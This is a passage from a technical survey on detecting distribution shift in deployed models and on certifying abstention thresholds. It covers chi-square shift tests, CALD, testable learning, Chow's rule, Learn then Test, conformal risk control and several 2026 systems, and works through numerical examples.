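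A few right answers can remove much of the need for the assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the model's predictions in place of the missing answers, then corrects the bias with a small labeled sample. Suppose the predictions imply an error rate of 8% on 10,000 new cases. On 200 new cases with known answers, they imply 9%, but the true rate for those cases is 14%. Adding the 5-point difference to the 8% gives an estimate of 13%. This works even after a concept shift, if the 200 cases are a random sample of the new ones.

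### How much data a shift test needs

A user can in principle detect a change in the inputs, but may need a large batch of cases to do so. Suppose each case has d independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and known means. To check whether the means have moved, the user averages each input over n new cases, squares the difference between each average and its known mean, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by n. Without a shift, the result follows a chi-square distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). If one input's mean has moved by 0.5, the expected result rises by n × 0.5², or n/4.

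With 65 cases, the rise is about 16. The noise has a standard deviation of 4.5 in 10 dimensions and 45 in 1,000, because every input adds noise and only one adds a signal. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test performs as follows.

| Dimensions | Cases needed for 80% power | Power with 65 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 65 | 80% |
| 100 | about 162 | 30% |
| 1,000 | about 467 | 10% |

In 1,000 dimensions, a test on 65 cases reports no shift 95% of the time when the shift is absent and 90% of the time when it is present. A negative result is therefore almost no evidence that the data are unchanged, so the result for a shift of this size should be "not assessable", as with the weak vibration fault.

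Another test may need fewer cases, depending on the kind of shift. If the user tests each of the 1,000 inputs separately and divides the 5% false alarm rate among them, about 96 cases are enough to detect the shift of 0.5 in one input. If instead all 1,000 inputs shift by the same small amount, and the squared shifts still add up to 0.25, the separate tests need about 4,900 cases, while the chi-square test still needs 467. These figures assume that the user knows the old means exactly. A user who estimates them from an old sample as large as the new one needs twice as many cases in each sample.

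In a very large batch, the chi-square test can detect shifts so small that they rarely matter. With 100,000 cases in 10 dimensions, it has 80% power to detect a shift of only 0.013 standard deviations in one input.

### Alarms for changes that do no harm

Several methods are designed to detect only the shifts that reduce accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a family of these methods that relies on disagreement between models, because models that agree on familiar data tend to disagree more on data where their accuracy has fallen.

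Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, apply this idea to prior-fitted networks, which make predictions for a new table of data from labeled examples without retraining. Their monitor, CALD, temporarily retrains the last part of the network both to give the right answers on a small set of labeled old cases and to contradict its earlier predictions on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, so the error on the labeled cases stays high. If the new cases are different, the network can meet both goals, and the error falls. CALD raises an alarm when the error is lower than in 95% of trials with batches of old data.

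Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts with batches of 128 cases. They classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The better of two versions flagged at least 99% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% for the other. Among the seven harmless shifts, it flagged at most 8% of batches for four, but at least 92% for two others. In one of those two, accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. The maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test for any difference between two distributions, did worse, flagging nearly every batch for five of the seven harmless shifts.

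The comparison somewhat favors CALD because Nguyen and colleagues chose one of its settings for each dataset using known shifted data, which a user would not have. They report that a fixed setting gives similar detection on average. They also explain that no monitor of this kind can separate harm from novelty perfectly, because accuracy falls only if more cases land where the model makes mistakes, and a monitor without labels also responds to movement elsewhere. CALD does not cover pure concept shift or pure label shift.

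### Testable learning with distribution shift

Learning theorists have asked what a method can guarantee if it may refuse to answer. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) studies a learner that receives labeled training cases and unlabeled new cases. The learner must either reject the new dataset or accept it and supply a classifier. In the simplest version, a single unknown rule from a known family determines the right answers in both datasets. The learner must meet two conditions.

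- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases.
- **Completeness.** If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness applies only when there is no shift, so the learner may reject any dataset with a shift, including one on which the classifier would have been perfect. In terms of abstention, the definition limits false admissions under every shift but false abstentions only when there is no shift.

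Soundness limits how often the learner both accepts and is wrong, which is different from limiting the share of accepted datasets on which it is wrong. If δ is 5% and the learner accepts only 5% of the time under some shift, the guarantee would hold even if the classifier failed on every accepted dataset.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of the new inputs, because the learner tests the properties it relies on.

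1. Compute the moments of the new inputs up to degree k. These are averages of products of up to k inputs, such as the average of x₁x₂².
2. Reject if any moment differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree k to the training labels, and classify each new case by the polynomial's sign.

The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the data's moments. If the training and new data have matching moments, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data must also nearly agree on the new data. Klivans and colleagues apply this argument to the true rule by placing the rule between two polynomials, one never above it and one never below it. These inequalities hold for every possible input, including those absent from the training data.

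The method requires far less data than testing whether two distributions are identical, which takes a sample size that grows exponentially with dimension. But the number of moments can still be large. With 100 inputs, there are about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4.

A more efficient method sometimes works for rules with a flat boundary, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff. The learner estimates the boundary from the training data, marks the zone where its position is still uncertain, and rejects if too many new cases fall in that zone. This works well if the boundary passes through the center of the data. If the boundary lies far from the center, almost all training cases have the same label, and locating it can take a number of cases that grows exponentially with d. In that case, Klivans and colleagues use moments to check that almost all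 new cases lie on the same side too.

### What the guarantee costs

The computing time depends on the family of rules and on the training distribution, which the guarantee restricts. Klivans and colleagues derive the following rates for d inputs and an error of ε.

| Family of rules | Training inputs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the center | Normal, or similarly well-behaved | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
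| Any flat boundary, with no wrong labels | Normal | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniform over yes-or-no inputs | d to a power of order log(s/ε) |
| Convex regions | Normal | At least exponential in d |

Convex regions are much harder to learn under a shift, even with the option to reject, than they are without one. The time required is exponential in the number of inputs, d, whereas ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √d. For 100 inputs, 2^d is about 10³⁰ and 2^√d is about 1,000, although other factors in the full formula make the figure for ordinary learning larger.

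The guarantee also weakens when no rule in the family fits both datasets perfectly. Let λ be the smallest sum, over all rules in the family, of a rule's error on the training distribution and its error on the new one. The guaranteed error then rises from ε to ε plus a constant times λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

Concept shift enters the guarantee through the term λ. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every label reverses. A rule that is wrong on 10% of the training distribution is then wrong on 90% of the new one, and for every rule the two errors add up to 1. So λ equals 1, and the guarantee is useless. The learner must still accept with high probability, because the inputs have not changed. Without new labels, it cannot estimate λ or warn the user that λ is large.

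*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework from classes to numerical answers. If the learner accepts, its root mean squared error on new data is at most the best achievable training error plus λ plus ε, where λ is now defined by root mean squared errors. The computing time is polynomial in d and 1/ε for a network with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units, provided the training inputs are bounded and meet a further technical condition. For general networks, the bound on computing time grows exponentially with 1/ε and even faster with the number of layers.

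Numerical answers require the assumption that the answers in the new data are bounded, or at least do not have extremely heavy tails. If one case in a million has an answer that is off by 10,000, that case alone adds 100 to the mean squared error, and the unlabeled inputs may not reveal it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

### Abstaining case by case

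Rejecting a whole dataset is wasteful if only a tenth of its cases are unfamiliar. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) studies a learner that can abstain on individual cases. A wrong prediction incurs a loss of 1, and an abstention incurs a smaller fixed loss α. The learner receives n labeled training cases and n unlabeled new ones. It chooses its abstentions to minimize the worst-case total loss over all the rules in the family that fit the training labels.

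On average, the cost per case is at most

α · TV + 2v · log₂(3n)/n.

Here TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap, and v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many different labelings the family of rules can produce. Suppose the training data miss a region that contains 10% of the new cases and match the rest, so that TV is 0.1. If an abstention counts as 0.2 of an error, v is 10 and n is 10,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. A learner that never abstained could be wrong on the entire missing region, which alone would add 0.10 to its error rate.

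The guarantee holds even if the learner does not know which region is missing, provided the same rule determines the answers in both datasets. It therefore does not cover concept shift, in which that rule changes.

Kalai and Kanade build on a model by Goldwasser, Kalai and co-authors called PQ learning. A PQ learner separately limits how often it predicts wrongly on new data and how often it abstains on data like the training data. Both bounds shrink only in proportion to √(v/n), which the earlier work shows is unavoidable. Kalai and Kanade instead penalize each abstention, which gives a bound proportional to v/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. With the numbers above, √(v/n) is 3.2% and v/n is 0.1%, before constants and logarithms. Klivans and colleagues show that a PQ learner can also be used as a learner that accepts or rejects whole datasets.

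A stricter approach guarantees every prediction. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a learner that predicts only where all the rules in a given family that fit the training data agree. If the true rule belongs to the family and the labels contain no mistakes, every such prediction is correct, whatever distribution the new case comes from. A shift can change only how many cases fall in the region of agreement, and the paper calculates the size of that region for several pairs of training and new distributions. For inputs that an adversary has altered, the learner also reports how large an alteration each prediction can withstand.

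To compare the two approaches, suppose each rule in the family labels one interval of a line positive and everything else negative, and all n training cases are negative. A short positive interval could still lie around any new point, so the rules that fit the training cases never all agree there, and the strict learner abstains on every new case. Kalai and Kanade's learner bases its decision on how many new cases a single interval could contain without including a training case. If the new data resemble the old, that number is small, so the learner can predict "negative" almost everywhere at little risk. If hundreds of new cases fall into one gap between training cases, a single interval could make all of them positive, so the learner abstains on them.

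The strict learner suits a user who needs every reported verdict to be right and can tolerate a very low reporting rate. If the user can assign a penalty to each abstention and accepts a guarantee that holds on average, Kalai and Kanade's learner is a better fit.

### Testing that accuracy has not fallen

These guarantees cover families of rules simple enough to analyze. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a method for any existing classifier. A user supplies a batch of unlabeled data, and the method tests whether the classifier's accuracy on the batch is no more than a margin m below its accuracy on a labeled test set.

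1. For each case, compute 12 numbers from the classifier's output, such as its highest class probability and the gap between its two leading classes.
2. On separate labeled data from the original source, fit a logistic regression that predicts from these numbers whether the classifier is right.
3. Apply the regression to the test set and to the user's data. The average predicted probability of being right is the estimated accuracy on each.
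4. Test the null hypothesis that the estimated accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than m. If the test rejects it at the 5% level, return "suitable". Otherwise, return "inconclusive".

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. Like Zhou's gates for equal means and tail sizes, the test requires positive evidence, so a small batch that would usually pass a shift test tends to be "inconclusive" here. If the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin is 3 points, and accuracy has not changed, the user's data and the test set each need about 860 cases for an 80% chance of a "suitable" result.

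The 5% error limit holds only if the logistic regression is well calibrated on the user's data, or if the user knows by how much it is off. If it overestimates accuracy on the new data by 5 points and is correct on the old data, a margin of 3 points must become −2, which means the estimated accuracy must be at least 2 points higher on the new data than on the old. Measuring the overestimate requires labels, so Pouget and colleagues suggest that the model's provider periodically label a small sample of user data. They state that without such knowledge, the filter has no guaranteed limit on false admissions.

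They made no such correction in their experiments and set the margin to zero. A false admission here is a "suitable" result for a batch on which the classifier was less accurate than on the test set.

| Task | User data | Correct decisions | False admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | Original source | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Land use in satellite images | Shifted | 91.9% | 1.8% |
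| Genetic changes in cell images | Original source | 100% | 0% |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Shifted | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Original source | 93.3% | 0.2% |

All five false admission rates are below 5%, although the uncertainty interval for the shifted cell images extends to about 12%. Most wrong decisions for the unshifted satellite images were false abstentions, since only 2.7% of unsuitable batches passed. When accuracy on the satellite images was more than 3 points lower than on the test set, the filter never returned "suitable" in about 8,400 trials.

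That record is less extensive than it appears because the satellite trials are far from independent. They reused 46 batches of user data with three trained models and many different splits of the labeled data. The method covers only covariate shift, and it assumes that the user honestly provides a representative sample. Because it tests average accuracy, a "suitable" batch can still contain a small group on which the classifier performs badly.

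### Monitors that adapt to drift

A monitor that runs for years will encounter many harmless changes, and one way to avoid constant alarms is to let its threshold adapt. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyzes a monitor that raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises by η(1 − α) after each alarm and falls by ηα after each quiet step, where α is the target alarm rate and η sets the speed of adaptation. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, the threshold rises by 0.045 or falls by 0.005, so the rises and falls balance when 10% of steps produce an alarm.

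The alarm rate therefore returns to 10% after any fault that stops growing. If a fault suddenly raises every score by 2, the monitor produces 2/η = 40 extra alarms in total, then returns to its usual alarm rate even though the fault persists. If a fault raises the score by 0.0005 per step, the alarm rate settles at 11%, however large the fault becomes. After 16,000 steps, this fault would have raised the score by 8, or eight standard deviations of the noise in Atarmla's simulations.

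A second detector can monitor the alarm rate for small changes. In 40 simulated runs, a drift raised the rate from 10% to 11.6%. One version of the detector, which treated alarms as independent events, found the drift in only 12% of runs. Another version, which allowed for the threshold's adjustments making the alarm rate steadier, found it in every run. But a harmless drift of the same speed would have set off this version too.

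Atarmla proves that no rule can avoid this problem if it must tolerate a whole class of drifts. Suppose each observation is the sum of a harmless drift, a possible fault and random noise, and the user requires a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every drift in the class. Let A and B be two drifts in the class, and suppose a fault equals A − B.

- If drift B occurs together with the fault, the observations follow B + (A − B) = A, plus noise.
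- If drift A occurs without a fault, they also follow A, plus noise.

The observations have the same distribution in both situations, so every rule raises an alarm with the same probability in both. That probability is at most 5% for drift A alone, so it is also at most 5% when the fault is present. More data or a better algorithm cannot change this.

For example, suppose a temperature sensor's readings may rise or fall by up to 0.1 degrees per day with the season.

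| Situation | Seasonal drift per day | Fault per day | Change in reading per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming season, no fault | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Cooling season, with a fault | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

After 30 days, the fault has added 6 degrees, and the reading is 3 degrees higher, just as it would be in a warming season. In general, if the monitor must tolerate every drift up to some speed, a fault of up to twice that speed can stay hidden, however large it becomes.

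This is a worst-case result, as Atarmla acknowledges. A fault of 0.2 degrees per day stays hidden only if seasonal drift is in the opposite direction. Without seasonal drift, the reading rises by 0.2 degrees per day, faster than any tolerated change, and a monitor could detect it. But a fault of 0.1 degrees per day or less looks like a tolerated drift even without seasonal drift.

Faults slightly outside the hidden range are also hard to detect. For normally distributed noise, Atarmla gives an upper bound on the detection rate that depends on the distance between the noise-free observed path and the nearest tolerated drift. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all time steps. If it is half the standard deviation of the noise, a rule with a 5% false alarm rate can detect the fault at most 25% of the time.

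A self-adjusting monitor can enlarge the hidden range without anyone intending it. The faster its threshold adapts, the faster the drifts it absorbs, and operators who treat every absorbed drift as normal must also tolerate faults that develop at the same speed. Slower adaptation narrows the range but prolongs false alarms after a legitimate change. For the temperature sensor, the operators could narrow the range by specifying which drift is plausible in each month, or by occasionally comparing the sensor with a reference thermometer, which would give them some of the right answers.

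## How is the threshold for abstaining set?

When a diagnostic abstains, someone has to inspect the machine, repeat the test or go without an answer. If the engineers can put a number on how bad that is and how bad each possible error would be, they can calculate when the diagnostic should abstain.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the classic rule for setting the threshold in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a loss of c. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining is at least as good when 1 − p ≥ c. Because the total loss is the sum of the losses in individual cases, choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case also minimizes the expected total. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives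 the rule for any measure of loss, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from abstaining.

With two classes and c = 0.2, the rule is to answer "positive" if the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and to abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which of these three ranges the probability falls in. For example, a classifier that estimates 0.96 when the true probability is 0.88 still makes the same decision as one that estimates it exactly.

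Some errors are usually worse than others. For the vibration sensors, suppose that a missed fault has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and an abstention, which sends a technician to check, has a loss of 0.5. Let p be the probability of a fault.

| Report | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 10p | p is below 0.05 |
| "Alarm" | 1 − p | p is above 0.5 |
| Abstain | 0.5 | p is between 0.05 and 0.5 |

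Without the option to abstain, engineers would switch from "clear" to "alarm" at p = 1/11, or about 0.09, where either verdict costs 0.91 on average. If a technician's visit cost more than 0.91, they would never abstain. If it cost 0.2, they would abstain for every p between 0.02 and 0.8.

The cutoffs depend only on the costs, but p depends partly on how common faults are. Suppose a model learned from a fleet in which 10% of machines were faulty, and it gives one machine a fault probability of 0.3. In a fleet where 1% are faulty, the same readings imply a probability of about 0.04, so the engineers should report "clear" instead of abstaining. In *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) recommend correcting the probabilities for the new balance of classes before applying an abstention rule. The correction tended to improve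 several of the rules they tested. The exception was a rule whose cutoffs were chosen by searching data with the old balance.

### Why costs alone are not enough

Chow's rule assumes complete knowledge of the class probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and co-authors, who found that the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors. They proposed a separate cutoff for each class.

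Separate cutoffs can't help if the reported probabilities are far from the actual fault rates. Suppose a model reports a fault probability of 0.02 for machines of an unfamiliar type, and 40% of them are faulty. The rule abstains only when the probability falls between the cutoffs, and 0.02 is below the lower one, so the engineers would report "clear". Their average loss would be 4, compared with 0.5 if they had abstained.

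In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two unfamiliar tasks to a small language model that picks one option from a list. The model had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial tweets into 20. Among the 5% of answers in which it was most confident, 30% to 60% were wrong, so no confidence cutoff could have selected a large set of reliable answers.

The gate therefore has to come before Chow's rule, and its strictness can also be based on expected loss. Suppose that the average loss from a report is 0.1 when the estimator works and 4 when it doesn't. If the estimator fails on a share q of the cases that pass the gate, the average loss from reporting is 0.1(1 − q) + 4q. This is below 0.5, the loss from abstaining, as long as q is below about 10%. The engineers then need evidence that the estimator fails on at most 10% of the cases that pass the gate.

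Many users set such a limit directly, without specifying costs. Shrikumar and colleagues call this bounded abstention and consider it more common in practice. Their example is the British guideline for automated diabetic eye screening, which recommends at least 85% sensitivity and at least 80% specificity.

### How many cases it takes to certify a gate

To find out how often the gate lets bad estimates through, the engineers collect calibration cases, for which they know the right answer. They run the gate and count the failures among the cases it admits. If the true failure rate is q and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in m admitted cases is (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

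q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

Fourteen cases without a failure are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 20%, and 59 are enough for 5%. When m cases all pass and m is large, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m. If some cases fail, the exact binomial distribution gives the number of cases needed.

| Failure rate to certify | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
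|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A test on a small sample can also reject a good gate. With 59 cases and a 5% limit, a gate whose true failure rate is 1% has only a 55% chance of passing, because a single failure rejects it. With 124 cases and two failures allowed, its chance rises to 87%.

The engineers have to choose the number of cases in advance. Suppose they plan on 59, see one failure, and continue to 93 hoping to see no more. A gate with a true failure rate of 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

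### Trying several thresholds

Most gates have an adjustable threshold, such as the largest permitted distance from the training data, and the engineers want the loosest setting that is still safe. If they test 20 settings on the same cases and keep the loosest that passes, they are more likely to accept an unsafe setting by chance than if they had tested only one. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate exceeds the limit, and rejecting it certifies the threshold. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few failures if the rate were exactly at the limit.

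The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25%, so certifying a failure rate of 5% takes 117 failure-free cases instead of 59.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The engineers order the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually from strict to loose. They test each one in turn at the full 5% level and stop at the first that fails. In this example, the limit on the failure rate is 10%.

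| Gate | Cases admitted | Failures | P-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 40 | 0 | 1.5% | Certified |
| Strict | 70 | 2 | 2.4% | Certified |
| Loose | 100 | 6 | 11.7% | Not certified, so testing stops |
| Loosest | 130 | 7 | 4.6% | Not tested |

To see why this works, suppose the loose gate is the first in the order whose true failure rate is above 10%. The engineers can certify an unsafe gate only if the loose gate passes its test, because otherwise they stop there. The loose gate has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many gates come after it. The drawback is that the loosest gate remains uncertified, although it would have passed if tested on its own.

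The sequence can also end too early because the strictest threshold admits too few cases. With 20 admitted cases and no failures, the p-value for a 10% limit is 12%, so the first test fails and the engineers certify nothing. In one run by Saeed and colleagues, the strictest threshold failed and ended the sequence, though some looser ones would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop thresholds that admit fewer than 25 cases. They also describe a version that starts at several points in the order and divides the 5% among them.

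Learn then Test can calibrate a gate together with the estimator behind it. In an experiment with small images from ten classes, one threshold set which images the gate rejected as unfamiliar, and another set how many candidate classes the system listed for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues wanted the gate to reject at most 5% of familiar images, and the lists to contain the right class for at least 99% of the familiar images it admitted. They certified a pair of thresholds only if it passed a test for each target. The method was allowed to miss a target in up to 10% of random data splits, and with 8,000 calibration images, one version did so in 10%. The gate also rejected over 99% of images from another collection. That rate was measured on one kind of unfamiliar image and isn't guaranteed, since the method has no calibration data for other kinds.

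### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal risk control is less demanding. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a setting λ that makes a system more cautious as it rises, and a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases with λ. Given n calibration cases with losses L₁(λ) to Lₙ(λ), the method picks the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

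where α is the target. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The proof has three steps.

1. Imagine that the loss of the new case is known too, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. This λ′ doesn't depend on which of the cases is the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α.
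3. The formula replaces the unknown loss with 1, the worst possible value. The setting it picks is therefore at least as cautious as λ′, and its loss is no larger.

With α = 5% and a loss of 1 for each failure, 19 cases without a failure are enough, compared with 59 for the binomial bound. The guarantee from 19 cases applies only to the expected loss, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation is taken over both the new case and the random choice of calibration cases. Some calibration sets produce a threshold that is too loose, and stricter thresholds from other sets offset this in the average. A gate with a failure rate of 10%, twice the target, has a 13.5% chance of showing no failures in 19 cases. Engineers who calibrate once and then rely on the result for years would probably prefer the binomial bound's stronger guarantee.

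The method's results vary in this way on real data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to mark polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the system missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average met the target, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

Selective risk, the error rate among reported cases, doesn't meet the condition that greater caution never increases the loss. A gate that admits 100 cases with 5 failures has a selective risk of 5%. If a stricter gate removes 50 of these cases but only one of the failures, the risk rises to 8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount when the loss can both rise and fall as caution increases. To fix this, they replace the loss at each setting with the largest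 loss at that setting or any more cautious one.

Engineers could instead limit the share of all cases in which the system reports a wrong result, because withholding more results can never increase it. This guarantee is weaker, since if the system reports on only 20% of cases, a 5% limit still allows a quarter of its reports to be wrong. Learn then Test doesn't require a measure that never increases as more results are withheld, so it can directly limit selective risk, the share of reports that are wrong.

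*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on any valid procedure of this kind. The construction still requires exchangeable cases and a prediction model that stays fixed after calibration.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these conformal guarantees rely on exchangeability, an assumption that *KMM-CP* (2026) calls "rarely realistic in practice".

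Suppose a gate fails on 20% of admitted cases in cold weather and 2% in warm weather. Engineers calibrate it on 100 cold cases and 900 warm ones and find 20 + 18 = 38 failures, or 3.8%. If they then use it through a winter in which half the admitted cases are cold, 11% of admitted cases will fail, even though the gate and the estimator are unchanged.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani and co-authors, corrects for this by weighting each calibration case by the density ratio, which is the frequency of such inputs in the new data divided by their frequency in the old data. Here the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a cold case and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a warm one. The weighted failure rate is (20 × 5 + 18 × 0.56)/1,000, or 11%, so the engineers would see they need a stricter gate.

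Weighting reduces the effective sample size. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for estimating it, which is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of only 360. Guarantees that depend on the largest weight can be much more pessimistic. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the density ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Scaling a bound by the largest ratio is equivalent to dividing the size of the calibration set by about 21, although the rule of thumb gives an effective size of more than three quarters of the original.

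The correction also has conditions of its own.

- The calibration data must include every kind of input that can occur in the new data. If the engineers never calibrated below −20 °C, no weight can make up for the missing cases, and the gate should reject them.
- The change must be a covariate shift, because weights do nothing against concept shift.
- Someone must know the density ratio. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls this the key assumption.

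Users usually estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Errors in this estimate carry over to the guarantee. If the engineers expect 30% cold cases when the true share is 50%, they calculate a weighted failure rate of 7.4% and might approve a gate for an 8% limit, although it fails 11% of the time. Such an error is easy to notice with one yes-or-no input, but with a hundred inputs, estimating the ratio may be harder than the original problem, and a few very large weights can dominate the result, as in importance sampling.

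Barber and co-authors instead bounded how much the guarantee can weaken when the data are not exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to such data. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, so it provides a simple bound. If the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case from another, an error rate guaranteed to be at most 5% can rise to at most 5% plus this distance. In the weather example, the distance is 0.4, so the bound is 45%, while the true failure rate is 11%. This bound needs no weights, but it is useful only for small shifts, and the engineers would still have to know how large the shift is.

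### A threshold for each known regime

Engineers who expect a few distinct conditions can calibrate a threshold for each. Saeed and colleagues do this in SHIFT-JEV, a system for language models that choose among fixed options. A separate model uses signals such as the gap between the two leading options to predict how likely each answer is to be wrong, and the system withholds answers whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Saeed and colleagues certify the threshold for each known condition with fixed-sequence testing. The system assigns a new input to the condition with the most similar examples. If the input is too far from all of them, the system treats its condition as unknown and applies the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar data and one on two other tasks that stand in for a shift.

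The guarantee covers inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration data of a known regime. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often the system's error rate exceeded its 10% target. They tested two language models on nine shifted datasets with three training runs each, which gave 27 results per model.

| Rule | Small model: target missed | Small model: reporting rate | Larger model: target missed | Larger model: reporting rate |
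|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, one threshold | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Learned risk score from uncertainty signals, one threshold | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| SHIFT-JEV with routing | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for every input | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

The choice of score made the biggest difference for the small model. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a cutoff on the highest probability doesn't transfer between tasks with different numbers of options. The system missed the target just as often without routing, so routing contributed almost nothing. Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked better, but Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation. The 27 results reuse the same test items, so small differences between the counts mean little.

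An earlier version of the risk score included the distance from familiar data, which made the score worse. It had learned from the two stand-in tasks that the model tends to be wrong on distant inputs. But the model was right on some easy, unfamiliar inputs, and some of its confident errors were on inputs that looked familiar.

SHIFT-JEV never exceeded its 5% error target, but only because it reported almost nothing. Most runs produced no certified threshold. The calibration sets contained 60 to 350 answered cases, and with so few, a threshold passes only if the observed error rate is below about 2% to 3%. Readers need the reporting rate to interpret "no violations" in such a table.

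Certifying a new threshold once labels arrive can recover many of the withheld answers. With the threshold from the original data, neither model answered any requests to a virtual assistant. Saeed and colleagues then retrained the models on data that included such requests and certified a new threshold on 160 labeled cases. The small model answered 44.5% of the requests with 4.5% errors, and the larger one answered 67% with 3.5% errors. But the small model's error rate on its original tasks was then 11.6%, which is above the target. Saeed and colleagues also describe certification on 160 cases as fragile.

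### When abstentions come in runs

The number of calibration cases is misleading if the cases are not independent. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) sets the alarm threshold of a robot monitor at the 571st smallest of 600 scores from normal operation. Conformal prediction would use the same rank for a false alarm rate of 5%. However, each score comes from a short window of a recording, and several windows may come from the same one, so Or claims only that the threshold describes the calibration sample.

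*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows how far off such a threshold can be. Its monitor checks predictions of how many more cycles an engine will last. True remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs, so the monitor compares each prediction with the last k it accepted for the same engine. If the new prediction doesn't fit with those, the monitor withholds it and passes the case to a person.

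The thresholds were first set as if each window of sensor data were independent, so that the monitor would withhold 5% of sound predictions. But consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, and the monitor compares new predictions with a history that excludes withheld ones. If the predictions have really changed, the monitor keeps comparing new ones with outdated values, so one rejection can lead to a run of them. With k = 5, the monitor withheld 14.0% of the sound predictions, and for one engine in ten it withheld about a third or more.

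Their solution is to apply conformal risk control to whole engines.

1. Run the monitor on the full history of each calibration engine, and record the share of sound predictions that it withholds.
2. Repeat this with all thresholds multiplied by a factor λ, for a range of values from 1 upward.
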